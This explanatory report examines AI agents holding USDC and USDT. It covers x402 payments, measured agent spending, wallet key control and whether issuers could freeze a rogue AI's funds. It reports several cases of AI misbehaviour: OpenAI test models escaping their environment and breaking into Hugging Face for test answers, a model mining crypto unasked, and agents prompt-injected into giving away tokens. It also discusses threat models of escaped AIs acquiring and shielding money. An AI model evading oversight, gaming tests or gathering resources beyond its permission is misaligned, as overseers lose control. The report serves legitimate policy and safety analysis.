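An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as researching a market or booking a trip. It can hold USDC or USDT at an address, as the translator does. Circle, Tether and the US exchange Coinbase all offer wallets or wallet software for agents. Agents have spent very little so far. In almost every known case, a person set up the wallet and put the money in it.

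### Why agents use dollar tokens

A program can't open a bank account because it has no legal identity, but it can create a blockchain address instantly. When Circle launched its tools for agents in May 2026, Allaire said financial infrastructure had "historically been built for people" (Circle, 2026). In *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, Coinbase employees Reppel and Nickerson (2026) complain that agents must stop and wait for human approval whenever a task costs money.

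Many of the things agents buy are also too cheap for a card payment. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the payment company Stripe's standard US online fee as 2.9% plus 30 cents. That fee is about 30 times the price of a one-cent purchase. Sending USDC on Base, a blockchain run by Coinbase, costs less than a cent, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026).

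Agents don't strictly need tokens. Companies that sell to them, such as web-scraping and image services, also accept cards, according to a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*. Tokens mainly let a developer or an agent buy a single query without opening an account or subscribing.

### A one-cent payment, step by step

Suppose the translator has an agent that collects technical terms from websites, and the agent buys a page from Firecrawl, a service that charges one cent per query. The agent can pay through x402, a standard that Coinbase released in May 2025. x402 is the most widely used payment standard for agents, according to *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for TRM Labs. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a web status code from the 1990s that hardly anyone had used.

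1. The agent requests the page from Firecrawl's server.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price, an address and the tokens it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to move one cent of USDC to that address.
4. A facilitator, a company that relays such payments, checks the authorisation, submits it to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
5. The USDC contract checks that neither address is frozen and moves the cent. The server then sends the page.

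Nobody approves the payment as it is made. The wallet's provider could still refuse to sign it, and the facilitator could refuse to relay it, so it can be stopped without Circle's blacklist.

Other companies have released competing standards. Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched the Machine Payments Protocol in mid-March 2026, with contributions from Visa. According to Visa, the protocol handled about $25,000 in roughly 115,000 payments in its first few weeks.

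### How much agents really spend

In October 2026 Chainalysis counted more than 138 million agent payments on Base. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) presents this figure as a sign of a boom. FintecDaily reports that 87% of the payments were for ten cents or less. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined such payments one by one and found that most were not evidence of real customers. The table compares that paper's count with two others.

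| Count | Blockchains | Period | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge | Base, Solana, Polygon | May 2025 to about September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Ling and colleagues | Base | 280 days to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Jin and colleagues | Base | 30 days to early August 2026 | 11.6 million | $639,049 | 5 cents |

Almost all of the money moving through x402 is USDC. Hodge puts USDC's share at 99.6% of the value, and a Keyrock report cited by OpenZeppelin (2026) puts it at 98.6% for the year to April 2026. USDT, the larger token overall, is almost absent, so Circle is the only issuer that could freeze much of this money.

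Other published totals are much larger. Bitquery found $2.59 billion of x402-type payments in August 2026, but all except $317 million went through one bridge contract unrelated to agents. The remaining $317 million is still about 500 times the monthly figure from Jin and colleagues, probably because the studies count different transfers. When Ling and colleagues included every USDC transfer on Base made with a signed authorisation, instead of only those sent by known x402 facilitators, the value rose from $44 million to $772 million, although the number of payments rose by less than 3%.

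Even the smaller totals include a lot of money that moved between linked addresses. Ling and colleagues traced which addresses had funded which others, and where the money ended up. They found that 21% of the payments were fictitious, because the payer and the seller were the same wallet or belonged to a closed group that passed money around. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked addresses. These might belong to one company moving its own money, so the researchers count the payments as neither fake nor independent purchases. Only 15% reached an address with no known link to the payer.

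Anyone can easily produce such payments because the facilitators cover the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million would take about $356,000 in fees. They could trace only $187,861 to services they could name. The true amount of independent spending lies between that and $20.3 million.

Identifying which of the independent payments came from AI is harder still, because an ordinary script that runs every hour leaves the same record as an agent. Hodge first removed suspicious payments, which left $25.6 million, then applied a strict test and a loose one. About $150,000 of the remaining money (0.6%) appeared to come from agents under the strict test, and about $1.9 million (7.5%) under the loose one. The tests classify a payer as a script if it always pays the same price, so they miss any agent that uses only one service. Hodge estimates that agents moved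 about $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026.

These studies measure payments, not holdings. They would leave out an agent that held $1 million but never bought anything through x402, or one that only traded on exchanges. There is no good estimate of how many dollar tokens AI agents hold.

### Who controls the key

How easily somebody can stop an agent's payment depends mostly on who controls the private key.

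| Who controls the key | Example | Who could stop a payment before the issuer |
|---|---|---|
| A wallet company | Coinbase's wallets for agents | The company, or the owner through the company's settings |
| The owner, together with a company | Circle's Agent Wallets | The owner or the company, since a signature needs both |
| The agent's own server | A self-custody wallet built with Tether's software | The owner, or whoever can switch off the server |
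| No person | A key created inside sealed hardware | Whoever can switch off the hardware |

#### Coinbase

Coinbase offers two arrangements. In Coinbase for Agents, launched in June 2026, an agent trades and pays from its owner's existing account. The owner can give it a separate portfolio so that the agent cannot use the rest of the money. At launch, Coinbase promised that owners would "soon" be able to set exact limits on trade size and spending.

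The other product gives the agent its own wallet. According to Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI*, owners can cap what the agent spends per session and per transaction, and Coinbase screens every transfer against the OFAC sanctions list before sending it to the blockchain. The private key stays on Coinbase's systems, in hardware designed so that even its operator can't read it, though Coinbase calls this self-custody. BlockEden.xyz (2026) reports that Coinbase's developers lose access to the key after deployment. Coinbase may therefore be unable to take the tokens, but it can block a transfer.

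#### Circle

Circle's Agent Wallets split the key into two parts, and every signature requires both. The agent never sees either part, and Circle cannot move the tokens without the owner's involvement. Circle also screens transfers for sanctions.

An owner can cap the agent's spending per transaction, day, week and month. In Circle's example, the agent may spend up to $100 per transaction, $500 a day, $2,000 a week and $5,000 a month. The owner can also restrict the agent to paying addresses on a list. Changing any of these rules requires a code that Circle sends by email.

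These controls depend on the security of the owner's email. By default only the owner receives the login code, but Circle notes that an agent with access to the owner's inbox can log in by itself. The code for changing a limit goes to the same address, so such an agent could presumably raise its own limits too. This is a realistic risk because many people want an assistant that reads their email.

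Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use* (2026) also warn that the limits may not work when a payment has no fixed amount at authorisation. In that case, the owner may only get an email afterwards.

The terms make the human who accepts them "fully responsible" for everything the agent does, including the actions of any other agents the agent creates and payments the human never asked for. Allaire described AI agents as "the customers" for these products, but under the terms an agent is only a tool of that human. Circle does not verify the agents and caps its liability at $250.

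Under its wallet terms, Circle may suspend anyone's access to the platform at any time, without notice. The terms also state that the wallet's controls do not let Circle freeze the tokens in it. This is true of the wallet software, but Circle issues USDC and can still freeze the wallet's address in that role. An owner who reads only the wallet terms could easily miss this.

#### Tether

Tether's Wallet Development Kit is free, open-source software for building self-custody wallets, and Tether says it is for AI agents as well as people. Tether's own app is also a self-custody wallet. The user holds the key and signs each payment on the device, according to The Block's *Tether launches self-custodial wallet supporting USDT, bitcoin and tokenized gold*.

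An agent that runs a self-custodial wallet on its own server can send transactions to the blockchain without going through a wallet company. Whoever builds the wallet has to add any spending limits, and the owner can stop a payment only by accessing the server or moving the tokens first. Tether can still freeze USDT in any wallet, even though it promotes self-custody as the basis for a system that "cannot be abused or disrupted by centralized entities".

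Circle's platform also lets owners connect a wallet they already have. Circle then never holds any part of the key and can only cut the agent off from Circle's software.

#### Keys that no person has

A developer can also have the sealed hardware create the key and give nobody a copy. In October 2024 the AI company Nous Research and the crypto research group Flashbots set up a chatbot this way, with an X account and an Ethereum wallet that its developers could not control directly. BlockEden.xyz describes their work as a model for Coinbase's design.

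Even then, people choose the program, pay for the hardware and can turn it off. Turning it off stops the payments. If they do so without a backup of the key, nobody can move the tokens again, though Tether could replace lost USDT.

### AI systems that have controlled crypto

Several AI systems have controlled real crypto, with people closely involved each time.

| Case | What the AI controlled | What people did |
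|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal, 2024 | Crypto worth more than $1 million at its height | The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin, and strangers sent it a joke token that soared in price. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, approved its posts and looked after the wallet. |
| Freysa, November 2024 | A prize of about $47,000 in ether | Developers told it never to pay out. Players paid to argue with it, and one talked it into sending the money. |
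| Alpha Arena, late 2025 | Six trading accounts with $10,000 each | The company Nof1 supplied the money and gave each account to a different model. Two of the six made a profit. |
| Robot dog "Bits", February 2026 | A USDC wallet for buying electricity | The robotics company OpenMind built the demonstration with Circle. |

Truth Terminal gained the most, but mainly because people found it entertaining, so it is better evidence that an AI can attract money than that an AI can manage it. Freysa was a game, but it showed that instructions to a model are a poor safeguard for money if strangers can talk to the model. The robot Bits found a charging station and paid for its own power without human approval, according to BlockEden.xyz. This was a company's demonstration, so it is weak evidence of how such a robot would perform in other settings.

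In *Let It Flow* (2025), a team led by researchers at Alibaba reported that a model in training had started using the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to or set up a wallet for it. The team found out after Alibaba's security systems flagged unusual traffic from the training servers. It is unclear whether the mining earned anything, and mining normally pays in native coins, not dollar tokens.

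Agents already pay for some of their own computing, usually with their owners' money. FintecDaily reports that payments for running language models (inference) were the largest category in Chainalysis's data. The payment records don't show whether any agent earns enough to cover its spending.

### Tests of whether AI can get money

Researchers have tested parts of this in controlled settings. RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, measures whether models have the skills to copy themselves and keep running without permission. It covers four areas: obtaining resources, copying the model's files, installing them on new machines and staying active there. It includes obtaining resources because an AI would need money to rent computers for its copies.

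The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups. When the institute used only the hardest versions of the tasks, that fell to nine groups. Models could rent computers from cloud companies but struggled with identity checks. The institute concluded that none of the models was yet a credible threat. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that success on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

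An AI that fails the identity checks at a bank or an exchange can still receive USDC at its own address, but somebody has to send it the tokens, or it has to earn or steal them.

In December 2025, Anthropic tested whether AI models could steal from smart contracts, using simulated copies of real blockchains so that nobody lost money. Its paper, *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 examined 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, which could have yielded $3,694. Running GPT-5 cost $3,476, which would have left a profit of about $218.

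That profit is tiny, and a real thief would also have had to get away with the money. But the economics change quickly as models improve and become cheaper to run. The models of late 2026 are much stronger than those in either test, so the 2025 results probably understate what current models can do. Still, these were tests, and no well-documented case shows an AI supporting itself for long on money it obtained without human help.

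The public record of freezes doesn't describe the holders, so it doesn't show whether Tether or Circle has ever frozen an AI agent's address. Agents can list themselves in public registries, and Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 such identities in August 2026. But registration is voluntary, and Hodge notes that nobody verifies the claims of ownership. An issuer could have frozen an agent's tokens in an ordinary fraud case without knowing that software held the key.

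## Whether an issuer could stop an AI that holds dollar tokens

If an AI stole dollar tokens, Tether and Circle could probably freeze many of them, as they do when people steal tokens. An AI that had earned its tokens lawfully would be much harder to stop, because no victim would report it and there might be no legal ground for a freeze. No law or published issuer policy appears to list an AI's control of an address as a reason to freeze it. A freeze also doesn't shut down the AI, so it would stop the AI only if the AI needed the money.

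### The argument in five premises

The argument that issuers can cut off a misbehaving AI's money depends on five premises:

1. Most of the AI's money is in issuers' tokens.
2. Somebody links the AI's addresses to it.
3. The issuer has grounds for a freeze and is willing to act.
4. The freeze takes effect before the AI moves the tokens.
5. The AI cannot easily replace what it loses.

If any of the first four fails completely, the issuer freezes nothing. If only the fifth fails, the freeze works but the AI carries on with new money.

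#### The money is in issuers' tokens

AI agents that pay for things online use USDC almost exclusively. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards, *AI Agents Conduct $73 Million in Autonomous Crypto Payments* (2026), treats this dependence on a single issuer as a hazard, because a problem at Circle could disrupt all the agents at once. The same dependence would give Circle power over an agent that misbehaved.

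But what agents spend doesn't reliably show what they own. Truth Terminal's fortune was mostly in a joke token. In May 2026 an attacker used a message in Morse code to trick two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, into giving away 3 billion DRB tokens, which neither Tether nor Circle issues. The tokens were worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes another agent, AIxbt, that lost about $100,000 in ether to an attacker.

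An AI with such assets would still need to pay with something that sellers accept, which at present is often USDC. Circle could therefore disrupt the AI's spending even though it couldn't freeze most of the AI's wealth. The disruption would be smaller if sellers started to accept other tokens.

#### Somebody links the addresses to the AI

Investigators have traced stolen tokens through hundreds of thousands of transactions, so an AI's payments would be visible. Finding out that an AI made them is harder. On 11 July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts that Hugging Face shut them out two days later and disclosed the break-in on 16 July, when it still didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that the intruders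 were its models.

The incident involved no tokens, but it shows that a victim can know about a crime for days without knowing that an AI committed it. Hugging Face also had help, and its chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). If an AI had no developer watching it, nobody would come forward. Marino and Juels warn that people may be unable to tell an AI's activity on a blockchain from a human's.

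This matters a great deal when the only complaint is that an AI controls the money, but hardly at all for stolen tokens, because the issuer only has to link the address to the theft.

#### The issuer has grounds and is willing

Tether often freezes tokens without a court order. It also seems to want limits on what AI agents can do with money. In October 2026, it invested $15 million in Mural, which builds controls for AI-driven payments, including identity checks (Brooks, 2026, *Tether backs Mural to build guardrails for AI payments*).

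An issuer that freezes a thief's tokens might not freeze an AI's. Both issuers are trying to attract AI agents, and developers might leave if an issuer froze addresses just because software controlled them. Circle has also said that it freezes tokens only when the law requires it, although its behaviour after the Binance theft makes that less certain.

If a court or agency ordered a freeze, the issuer would have to comply whether or not it wanted to. But the court or agency would need its own legal grounds for the order, and it might not have any for some AI systems.

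#### The freeze lands in time

After the Binance theft, issuers froze about 78% of the stolen dollar tokens that were in a form they could freeze, even though the thieves expected a freeze. They might freeze a smaller share of an AI's tokens, because the AI could watch its addresses all day and react within seconds, while the issuer would still have to find people to approve the freeze.

Even an AI that reacts quickly needs someone to buy the tokens it wants to sell. The Binance thieves lost about 12% on one large batch by selling in a hurry. An AI with as much to sell would face the same shortage of buyers, but one with only a few thousand dollars' worth would not.

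Marino and Juels suggest that a platform that can freeze tokens could require evidence of human approval, such as a face or fingerprint scan in a phone app, before an unusual-looking transfer goes through. They also want research into how an AI might deceive people into approving transfers without thinking. Neither Tether's nor Circle's token contract can require such approval today, so a wallet company could introduce the check more easily than an issuer.

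#### The AI cannot replace the money

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, examine AI systems that could pay for their own operation and keep running without people. In their model, an agent supports itself when

E[R] ≥ C,

where E[R] is the revenue it can expect over a period and C is what it spends over the same period on running models, tools, rented computers, transaction fees and failed attempts. A freeze takes the agent's savings. It can also interrupt revenue if customers pay into the frozen address, but it does not stop the agent from earning at a new one.

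Some agents would need little money to keep running. Qu and colleagues cite one model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, according to its developer. If an issuer froze $900,000 of such an agent's $1 million, the remaining $100,000 would keep it running for more than 11 years. Renting thousands of computers would cost much more, so a freeze could keep an AI small even if it couldn't shut it down.

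Earning the money back may also become easier. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index as evidence that agents struggle to make a living. The index tests agents on real freelance projects, and in 2025 the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. That result is now out of date, and Qu and colleagues expect more kinds of work to become profitable for agents as models improve and running costs fall. But doing well on the test doesn't guarantee an income, and freelance platforms may check who their workers are.

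### A worked estimate

The first four premises can each be partly true. Suppose an AI has $10 million, and take the invented percentages in this table.

| Step | Invented share | Money remaining in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| The AI holds it in USDT or USDC | 80% | $8 million |
| Investigators link it to the AI | 50% | $4 million |
| The issuer agrees to act | 90% | $3.6 million |
| It is still in place when the freeze lands | 60% | $2.16 million |

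The issuers stop 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.216 of the money, or about 22%. This calculation adds two fractions to the rule for the frozen share. They were unnecessary in the Binance case because the addresses were obvious and the issuers agreed to act.

Attribution matters most in this example. If investigators found every address, the issuers would stop 43%. They would stop 36% if every token were caught before it moved, 27% if the AI kept all its money in issuers' tokens, and 24% if the issuers never refused. Attribution has the most room for improvement because it is the smallest fraction here. If another fraction were the smallest, that premise would matter most.

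The fractions also affect each other. Investigators could keep tracing until they had linked 80% of the tokens to the AI, but if only 40% were still in place by then, the result would be 23%, hardly better than before. Freezing early has a drawback too, because the AI would then know that somebody had found it.

Whether freezing 22% is enough depends on the AI's expenses. If it spent $200,000 a month and earned nothing, $10 million would last 50 months. The $7.84 million left after the freeze would last 39 months, 11 fewer. Investigators could use that time to find more addresses or the computers the AI runs on.

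### Whether the threat would drive an AI to other assets

Anyone can read the token contracts, so a capable AI would know that issuers can freeze its tokens. It could keep more of its wealth in assets with no issuer. If the AI in the example held 20% of its money in dollar tokens instead of 80%, the issuers would freeze only about 5% of it.

Avoiding dollar tokens also has drawbacks. Ether and bitcoin can lose a large part of their value in weeks, which is a problem for anyone with bills in dollars. Converting them costs money each time, and many sellers that deal with agents ask for USDC. An AI would have to weigh these drawbacks against the chance of a freeze. If avoiding dollar tokens cost a hypothetical 5% of its holdings a year, and a freeze meant losing everything, dollar tokens would be the better choice as long as the AI put the yearly chance of a freeze below 5%.

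The threat of a freeze would tend to drive away the holders that issuers have most reason to stop. An AI planning a large theft would expect a freeze and get rid of its dollar tokens, while an AI that pays its bills and harms nobody would probably think a freeze far less likely and keep its tokens.

People's behaviour suggests that this effect is limited. Marino and Juels observe that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers despite the issuers' controls, and they take this as a sign that the controls have limits. It also means that many criminals accept the risk of a freeze for convenience. An AI might do the same, or it might be more careful.

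### Four cases

| Case | Who would complain | Likely ground for a freeze | Hardest premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's agent exceeds its instructions | The company | The company's own request, or a court order | The issuer's grounds, if the money has gone to an innocent person |
| An AI has stolen tokens | The victim | Theft | Timing, and how much is in dollar tokens |
| An AI earned tokens lawfully and has no owner | Perhaps nobody | Perhaps none | The issuer's grounds |
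| A person holds tokens for an AI | Depends on what the AI does | Whatever the person or the AI has done | Attribution |

#### A company's agent exceeds its instructions

The company would normally stop the agent by changing the wallet's settings or switching off the server. It would need the issuer's help only if it had lost control of both. Tether could then freeze the agent's USDT and, once the company had proved it owned the money, reissue it to the company. Circle could freeze the agent's USDC but could not reissue it with its current code.

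More often, the money would already be gone. Marino and Juels mention an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip somebody about $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. If an agent made that mistake in USDC, its owner would have to persuade Circle or a court to freeze the tokens of a stranger who had only received a payment. The owner might well have a legal claim to the money, but neither issuer is likely to treat an honest mistake like a theft.

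#### An AI has stolen tokens

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that an AI outside human control could steal money by hacking, as North Korea has stolen billions, and use it to finance larger projects. Issuers are best prepared for theft because the victim reports it, the blockchain shows where the tokens went, and the issuer can freeze them without knowing whether the thief is a person or an AI.

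If an AI had carried out the Binance theft on its own, Tether and Circle could have responded in the same way and would have faced the same limits. Neither company can freeze bitcoin or ether, so from the start they would have no way to stop an AI that stole either one.

After a freeze, an AI thief would differ from a human one because police cannot arrest it and a prison sentence would not deter it. Taking the money would therefore be one of the few penalties available. The freeze should also be easy to make permanent, because the government wins a forfeiture case by default when nobody files a claim, and an AI that stole the tokens probably could not file one.

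#### An AI earned tokens lawfully and has no owner

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. Until it harms somebody, there is no crime, no victim and no stolen money for police to trace. Somebody might still want to stop it, for instance if safety researchers found it copying itself or preparing to do something dangerous.

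The existing legal grounds for freezing tokens are poorly suited to an AI that holds them. Sanctions listings cover the property of particular people, organisations and countries. In the Tornado Cash case, a federal appeals court held that the US Treasury could not sanction programs that nobody owned. Dollar tokens are easier to classify as property than that code was, but the Treasury would still have to show who owned them. Civil forfeiture requires a link to a crime. The GENIUS Act requires issuers to obey lawful orders, but it doesn't give courts or agencies new grounds to issue one against an AI.

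The remaining basis for a freeze is the issuer's own judgement. Tether could freeze the tokens if it judged that prudent. Circle would have to decide that the AI threatened the USDC network or had broken the *USDC Terms*, and it is unclear whether an AI can agree to those terms. If an issuer acts on 5% of the attributed money instead of 90%, the worked estimate falls from 22% to about 1%.

If an issuer did freeze the tokens, the freeze would probably last, even though it would be hard to justify. To appeal, a holder first needs proof of identity and proof of ownership. The AI would have neither, which would make the freeze almost impossible to contest.

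#### A person holds tokens for an AI

In this case the address looks like any other person's, and the name on the exchange account is real. Investigators would need evidence from outside the blockchain, such as messages, to show that the person was acting for an AI. The issuer could then freeze any tokens the AI had stolen, as it would for any accomplice. If the AI had earned them lawfully, a court would first have to decide what, if anything, was unlawful about holding them.

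If a person holds the tokens for the AI, a court can order that person to hand over the private key and can punish a refusal. The AI also depends on the person's honesty, because it could not sue if the person kept the money. But the person can pass identity checks and turn tokens into bank money, so freezing the tokens would block less of what the AI could spend.

Truth Terminal, whose creator looked after its wallet, was a simple example of such an arrangement.

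### Who would own the money

To act against an ownerless AI, a court might first find it an owner. Fagan (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that ordinary property law can do this. If people can trace an AI to its creator, the creator should own what it earns, as the owner of a cow owns the calf. The creator would also be responsible for taxes and harm. If nobody can trace the AI, Fagan would give it to whoever first takes control of it, and let governments or charities offer a bounty for dangerous ones.

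Fagan sees no benefit in making the government the automatic owner, because it would control nothing until somebody captured the AI. USDT is an exception because Tether can burn tokens and reissue them to a government without the AI's key, so a government could take the money before anyone captured the AI.

Leibo and colleagues draw on maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship that has caused damage and sell it to pay the victims when the owner is far away or unknown. They suggest that some AI systems could have a similar limited legal status, so that a judgment against an AI could lead to the seizure of its operating money. Civil forfeiture already lets the US government sue tokens directly when they are linked to crime. The proposal would extend this to harm that is not a crime, but it still requires harm, so it would not help against an AI that had only alarmed people.

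Legislators are mostly moving away from legal status for AI. The European Union has withdrawn its proposal for "electronic personhood", according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare that AI systems are not persons and forbid them to own property or bear liability (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025). The bill is still in committee (Ohio House, *House Bill 469*). Fox News reports that Missouri legislators introduced a similar bill and that a 2022 Idaho measure reserves personhood for human beings.

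The Ohio bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants courts to hold responsible the human who did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind", according to News From The States. This approach works for a company's agent or a person holding tokens for an AI, but it does little when there is no human left to find.

The summary of the Ohio bill mentions no power to freeze an AI's money. A ban on ownership by AIs could still matter indirectly, because the GENIUS Act requires issuers to have procedures for blocking transactions that break state law. A regulator might argue that a payment to an ownerless AI breaks state law, but nobody has tested that argument.

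### What AI safety researchers have written

Several researchers suggest controlling AI through its access to money. Qu and colleagues suggest attaching legal obligations to a self-supporting agent's assets and making it possible to freeze or seize its funds, while people who enable or profit from the agent stay liable. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes strict identity checks at online financial services, cloud companies and freelance platforms to keep an AI that has escaped control from gathering resources. Unlike a freeze, those checks would restrict both what the AI can earn and what it can buy.

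Qu and colleagues also doubt how far central control can go. They argue that such control "affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread across companies and countries, and that even a few such agents could do a lot of damage. But they overstate one point when they say that nobody can disable a crypto wallet at the protocol level. Nobody can disable the key, but Tether and Circle can freeze the USDT or USDC at the address.

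Having fewer and poorer agents would still be worthwhile, since they should do less harm. Freezes may also work better in the early years. Qu and colleagues expect that developers will at first prefer to share a wallet with copies of an agent so that they can take some of the profit. Freezing one shared wallet would cut off every copy that relied on it.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers planning for much worse emergencies. It lists data centres, networks, robots, production and electric power as the things an AI needs to survive, but not money. Leaving out money seems right for an AI that had already taken over such infrastructure, because it would no longer have to pay anyone. But an unpaid bill could stop an AI that still rents its computers.

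Gruetzemacher also recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, such as many AI systems competing for resources faster than people can intervene, and compares them to halts in stock trading. An issuer's power to pause a whole token could serve that purpose. But a pause would also stop every human holder's payments in that token on that blockchain, so it would suit only a very serious accident.

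Other critics doubt the danger is large enough to justify any of this. Marino and Juels acknowledge the view that fears about AI errors, misuse and misalignment are overblown, and that better training may make agents safe. If so, special powers over AI-held money would have drawbacks and little benefit. The small sums that agents now spend are a reason to wait, but they are weak evidence of what more capable systems will do.

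### How the power could harm lawful holders

An issuer that can freeze a dangerous AI's tokens can also freeze those of a business, a charity or the people trying to contain the AI. An attacker, human or AI, could try to misuse this power in at least two ways, and a government could misuse it openly.

The first is a forged request. Laura Spiekerman of the fraud-prevention firm Alloy said in Axios' *AI's threat to your money* (2026) that "AI is making fraud so convincing and so cheap to pull off." She was talking about banks, but issuers also have to decide whether a message is genuine. Tether works with more than 360 agencies in 73 countries, and a convincing imitation of any one of them might be enough. Tether does not publish the requests it receives, so outsiders could not easily tell whether this had already happened.

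Stolen keys would be worse, because somebody who controlled enough of Tether's keys could freeze any holder's USDT and then destroy it. The Binance theft showed that attackers can get valid signatures from a large company's systems. Requiring several approvals makes this harder, and an issuer that regained control could lift false freezes and replace destroyed tokens. But exchanges and lending services could suffer heavy losses in the meantime.

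A government could also pressure the issuers. It would need to persuade very few people, because two companies issue about 85% of all dollar tokens. Issuers also have disputes of their own, and Elem and Talmon list a case in which World Liberty Financial blacklisted $107 million in tokens belonging to the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun. Elem and Talmon warn that emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies, citing Israel's state of emergency, which the country has renewed repeatedly since 1948.

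If a rule let issuers freeze addresses because an AI controlled them, issuers would also sometimes freeze people's tokens by mistake, because an agent, a simple script and a person with a trading program can look the same on a blockchain. The translator might lose access to her savings because her agent buys web pages at night. Issuers could reduce these mistakes by asking holders to name a responsible human, but then nobody could hold dollar tokens privately.

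Many businesses are poorly prepared for a freeze. BlockSec finds that companies using dollar tokens focus on theft and key security, and give far less attention to the risk that an issuer will freeze their tokens.

Some protections would work against both forgery and pressure. Before acting on a request, an issuer could call the agency back on a number it already had. Letting freezes expire unless a court confirms them would also help, because a forger would have to deceive a judge as well as a compliance department to keep the tokens frozen.
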